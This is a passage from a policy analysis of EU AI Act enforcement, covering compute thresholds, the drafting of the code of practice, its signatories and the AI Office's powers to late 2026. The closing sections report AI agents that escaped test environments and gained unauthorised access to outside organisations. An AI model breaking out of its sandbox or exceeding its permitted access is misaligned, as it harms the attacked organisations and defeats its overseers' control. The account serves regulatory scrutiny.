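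Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users as a better simple measure. They argue that risk grows with the number of people exposed, and that a company would find it harder to disguise users than computation. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh reached a similar position by comparing AI with finance. However, nobody can count a model's users before its release, which is when safety testing is most useful. Developers also cannot reliably count the people who run an open model on their own machines. And even a single user is dangerous if that person wants help with malware. A user count would therefore work better alongside the compute threshold than in place of it.

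Amazon and Microsoft supported the CERRE project, and both would benefit if the threshold disappeared without a replacement. A threshold based on user numbers would suit them less, because they have so many customers. The paper formally recommends only that the AI Office "reconsider the role" of the thresholds. Its criticism would be much weaker if the most capable models were still the ones trained with the most computation. The paper's discussion of thresholds describes techniques that could break this link, but it does not identify a model below 10^25 FLOP that belongs in the strict class.

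Without a number, companies would have to rely on the Act's concept of systemic risk. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the concept builds uncertainty into the law instead of resolving it. The Commission has at least looked for other measures. In October 2025, it published six outside reports on how to classify models, including reports on compute thresholds, high-impact capabilities and a model's reach (European Commission, 2025).

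## The code of practice and the first months of enforcement

Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it doesn't explain how. Most of that detail is in the code of practice of 10 July 2025. Companies helped to shape the code, which could have weakened the duties or turned their vague wording into tests, reports and deadlines that a regulator can check. People who find the Act too weak and people who find it a real constraint disagree most clearly on which happened.

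### How the Act changed the idea of a code

Alexander Peukert, a law professor in Frankfurt, has analysed the code, which he helped draft. He co-chaired a working group and was responsible for the copyright rules, according to Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert*. He points out that neither Parliament nor the Council had proposed codes of practice in its negotiating position. The codes entered the text during the trilogue, and he writes that they "apparently emerged" from the three-country paper.

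The caution is justified because the trilogue left no public record, and both Spain and Google had suggested a code before the three governments wrote their paper. The paper explains the larger role of codes in Spain's next draft better than it explains where the idea of a code came from.

Unlike the paper, the Act combines a code with binding duties, so a company that doesn't sign must still show that it complies. In Peukert's reading, signing helps a company demonstrate compliance but doesn't prove it, and the Commission still judges each case. Only a harmonised European standard would create a legal presumption of compliance, and the Commission has not even requested one.

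The code had no legal effect until the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed it as adequate. They published their assessments on 1 August 2025, a day before the duties began to apply. The Commission could go further and give the code "general validity", which Peukert thinks would make it the only route to compliance, even for companies that never signed. If a code fails, the Commission can write common rules instead. Those rules might burden companies much more, so companies have a reason to help make a code work.

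The AI Office chose 13 independent experts to write the code without pay. Under the EU's data protection law, by contrast, companies or their associations draft the codes of conduct. The experts worked through three drafts and comments from about 1,000 participants. They did not need a consensus, and Peukert reports that they adopted rules that some or even most participants rejected.

Model providers had better access than anyone else. They attended special workshops with the chairs, while other participants mostly sent written comments and joined four plenary sessions in which few could speak. Peukert, who helped draft the code and so has some interest in defending the process, argues that this was justified because only providers have duties under these articles and can sign the code.

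National governments had little influence on the code. The AI Board started work after drafting had begun and mostly advised or observed, and no national authority was operating in time to contribute. France had helped put codes on the agenda, but it had no formal means of steering this one.

A critique on Verfassungsblog (2025) argued in April that the drafting fell short of the rule of law, because the code would shape how the Commission interprets binding duties, yet the process had no structured rules. Peukert shares part of this concern. Experts drafted the text, companies signed it and public bodies approved it, so no one is clearly accountable for the result. Until July 2030, the chairs also need the AI Office's permission to disclose details of the drafting.

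### What the code requires

Two of the code's three chapters cover the baseline duties. The transparency chapter contains a standard form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter has five measures, including rules for collecting text from the web. The AI Office kept the template for the public summary of training content out of the code, so all providers must use the template whether or not they sign the code.

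The safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) explains the procedure. A company first writes a framework that defines levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, and decides which levels are unacceptable. It then has to:

- identify the model's risks, always including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation;
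- test the model, work out how each harm could come about, and estimate its probability and severity;
- compare the results with the levels in its framework, and reduce the risk and repeat the assessment if it is too high;
- record all this in a report on the model and publish a summary.

The company must also specify which attackers its security should withstand. It must send a first report of a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on severity. Serious incidents include deaths, major cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights.

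The code contains much more than Article 55, including two things that critics had found lacking in the Act. Hacker and the Ada Lovelace Institute had wanted outsiders to test the models, and the code requires independent external evaluators as well as internal tests. The Stanford researchers had found that the Act's rules for these models required only one public disclosure, and the code adds public summaries of the framework and of each model report.

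Both additions have limits. In *From Code to Compliance*, a policy brief for the think tank interface, Prović (2025) notes that external evaluation is necessary only under specific circumstances. Companies also decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. AI Frontiers contrasts this with American aviation, where the regulator accepts less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours. A company could comply with much of the code by writing a lenient framework and following it. Wachter's objection to the baseline duties, that a provider can document poor results and still comply, therefore partly applies here too.

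### What changed between the drafts

| Version | Form | Main changes in substance |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | 36 pages | Starting point, with a wider range of risks than later drafts |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | 66 pages | Commitments with performance indicators |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | 18 commitments, 16 of them only for systemic-risk models | Fewer risks and weaker protection for whistleblowers, but less room to avoid external assessment |
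| Final code, 10 July 2025 | Three separate chapters | Four compulsory risks, and only a reference to existing EU law on whistleblowers |

In March 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that the safeguards in the third draft of the code had been "considerably diluted" since the first. Most of what remained came from the companies' existing practices and from international commitments that they should already have been meeting. The institute concluded that the code would for now be a useful compliance tool but would do little to raise safety standards. It still called the draft significant progress, because a shared standard would hold companies to the same practices and reassure businesses that buy their models.

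The weaker protection for whistleblowers is a real loss. Prović notes that the EU directive the final code cites would probably not protect employees outside the EU, and most leading laboratories are American.

In AI Frontiers, Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the drafts, is more positive about the standard the code sets and calls the code "a massive step in the right direction". He found that no company's own safety framework fully covered all four risks that the code requires companies to address. Anthropic's did not cover manipulation, for example, and Meta's omitted loss of control. Companies rarely estimated the probability of harm and usually checked only whether a model had reached a certain capability.

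These judgments can be reconciled. Most of the individual practices existed somewhere in the industry, as the institute thought, but no company followed all of them. The code requires a company with a thin safety framework to do considerably more than it did before.

Prović supports the institute's account of where the content came from. The code builds on an international consensus that includes the G7's Hiroshima process, and it mainly makes these principles more specific and gives them legal weight. The three governments had named the Hiroshima principles as a possible basis for their codes of conduct, so the safety chapter is closer to the governments' proposal in content than in legal force. The brief is an insider's assessment, since Prović works at the AI Office, but it warns that success depends on the office's expertise and on the political will to resist American pressure.

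Other think tanks were cautiously favourable. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reported complaints that the drafts had weakened fundamental rights and industry complaints that the rules went too far, but still presented the code as likely to help other countries govern AI. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre (EPC), considered it very important for safety that companies follow the code, but wanted to start a discussion about amending future versions.

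### Who signed

Twenty-six companies signed the code at the AI Office's invitation, among them Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha also signed, although the French and German governments had tried to spare them statutory duties. Mistral committed to the code within a week of its publication. The Ada Lovelace Institute had already reported in March that the only European provider subject to the systemic-risk rules, which it didn't name but was probably Mistral, called the Act "workable". This casts doubt on the fear that the rules would cripple European developers, though a company may call a law workable and still prefer not to have it.

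Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign at all. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code's "over-reach will throttle the development and deployment" of advanced models in Europe.

The Commission says it will generally trust companies that sign the code more and focus on whether they keep their commitments. Companies that don't sign must report their own measures and may receive more requests for information. In Peukert's analysis, only a harmonised standard can provide a "presumption of conformity", so AI Frontiers overstates the benefit of signing when it uses that term. The number of signatures is therefore evidence that companies preferred signing to the alternative, but not that they found the duties easy or are keeping them.

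Just before the code appeared, 46 chief executives asked for a two-year pause on the obligations for general-purpose models, but they didn't get it. The EU's "omnibus" law, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, postponed the rules for high-risk AI but kept 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement for general-purpose models. While the law was still under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that the delay would not directly affect the Office's enforcement powers over these models.

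### What the AI Office can do

The European Commission set out its procedures in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), two weeks before enforcement began. The Commission can demand as much access to a model as the provider's own employees have, which may include the weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal how the Commission is testing the model.

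The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations. Before doing so, it must consider their contracts with model providers over at least the previous 12 months. The Act doesn't require independent testing before a model is released, but it lets the regulator order such testing, which partly satisfies those who wanted outside checks.

The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if the case is urgent, there is a risk of serious damage, and it finds an apparent infringement. This power may matter more than the fines. AI Frontiers doubts that fines based on turnover will deter companies that spend far more than they earn.

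The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36. A Commission official gave slightly different figures to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, with 38 people in the safety team and 34 in the compliance team, out of 145 in the whole office. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Lawfare cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

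The code's drafters expected the systemic-risk duties to apply to between five and 15 companies at a time. A unit of 36 would then have two to seven people for each company. That may be enough to read reports and ask good questions, but it is probably too few to run the Commission's own tests on every major release. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for active enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, and that the first three to six months would set the tone for years.

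The office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which can alert it to systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, its members include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects providers to have their documentation ready and to have either signed the code or found another way to comply. The office also asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers before the office, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

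The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. In October she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the security questions included whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

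That question had become urgent over the summer. In July, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin, who cites Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the office also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. The answer could matter legally because Article 55 concerns systemic risks at EU level.

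### Whether the Act reaches into the laboratory

The Act exempts research and testing on a model before its provider places it on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so lawyers have questioned whether the Commission can act. A year earlier, AI Frontiers had argued that models a company uses only for its own research are a significant source of loss-of-control risk, and that neither the Act nor the code covers them.

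The answer may depend on which models were involved. Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already offering that model in the EU, the exemption would be harder to invoke, because once a systemic-risk model is on the market, its provider must assess its risks and secure it. The Commission would not say which versions were available in the EU (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Timing may also be a difficulty, because OpenAI's duties already applied in July but the Commission could not yet impose fines.

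The code could help the Commission here because its detailed steps would make a failure of risk assessment easier to identify than Article 55 alone. Signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must assess risks at set points throughout a model's development. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But a voluntary code can't extend the scope of the law, so if the exemption applies, a breach of the code would probably not be enough for a fine.

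The organisations that the agents attacked might then have to rely on liability law, but the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. For *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps this has left and the case for a new European approach.

The Commission has spoken more forcefully than it has acted. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers. As of 6 December 2026, there were no reports of a fine, a recall or a formal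 designation of a systemic-risk model.
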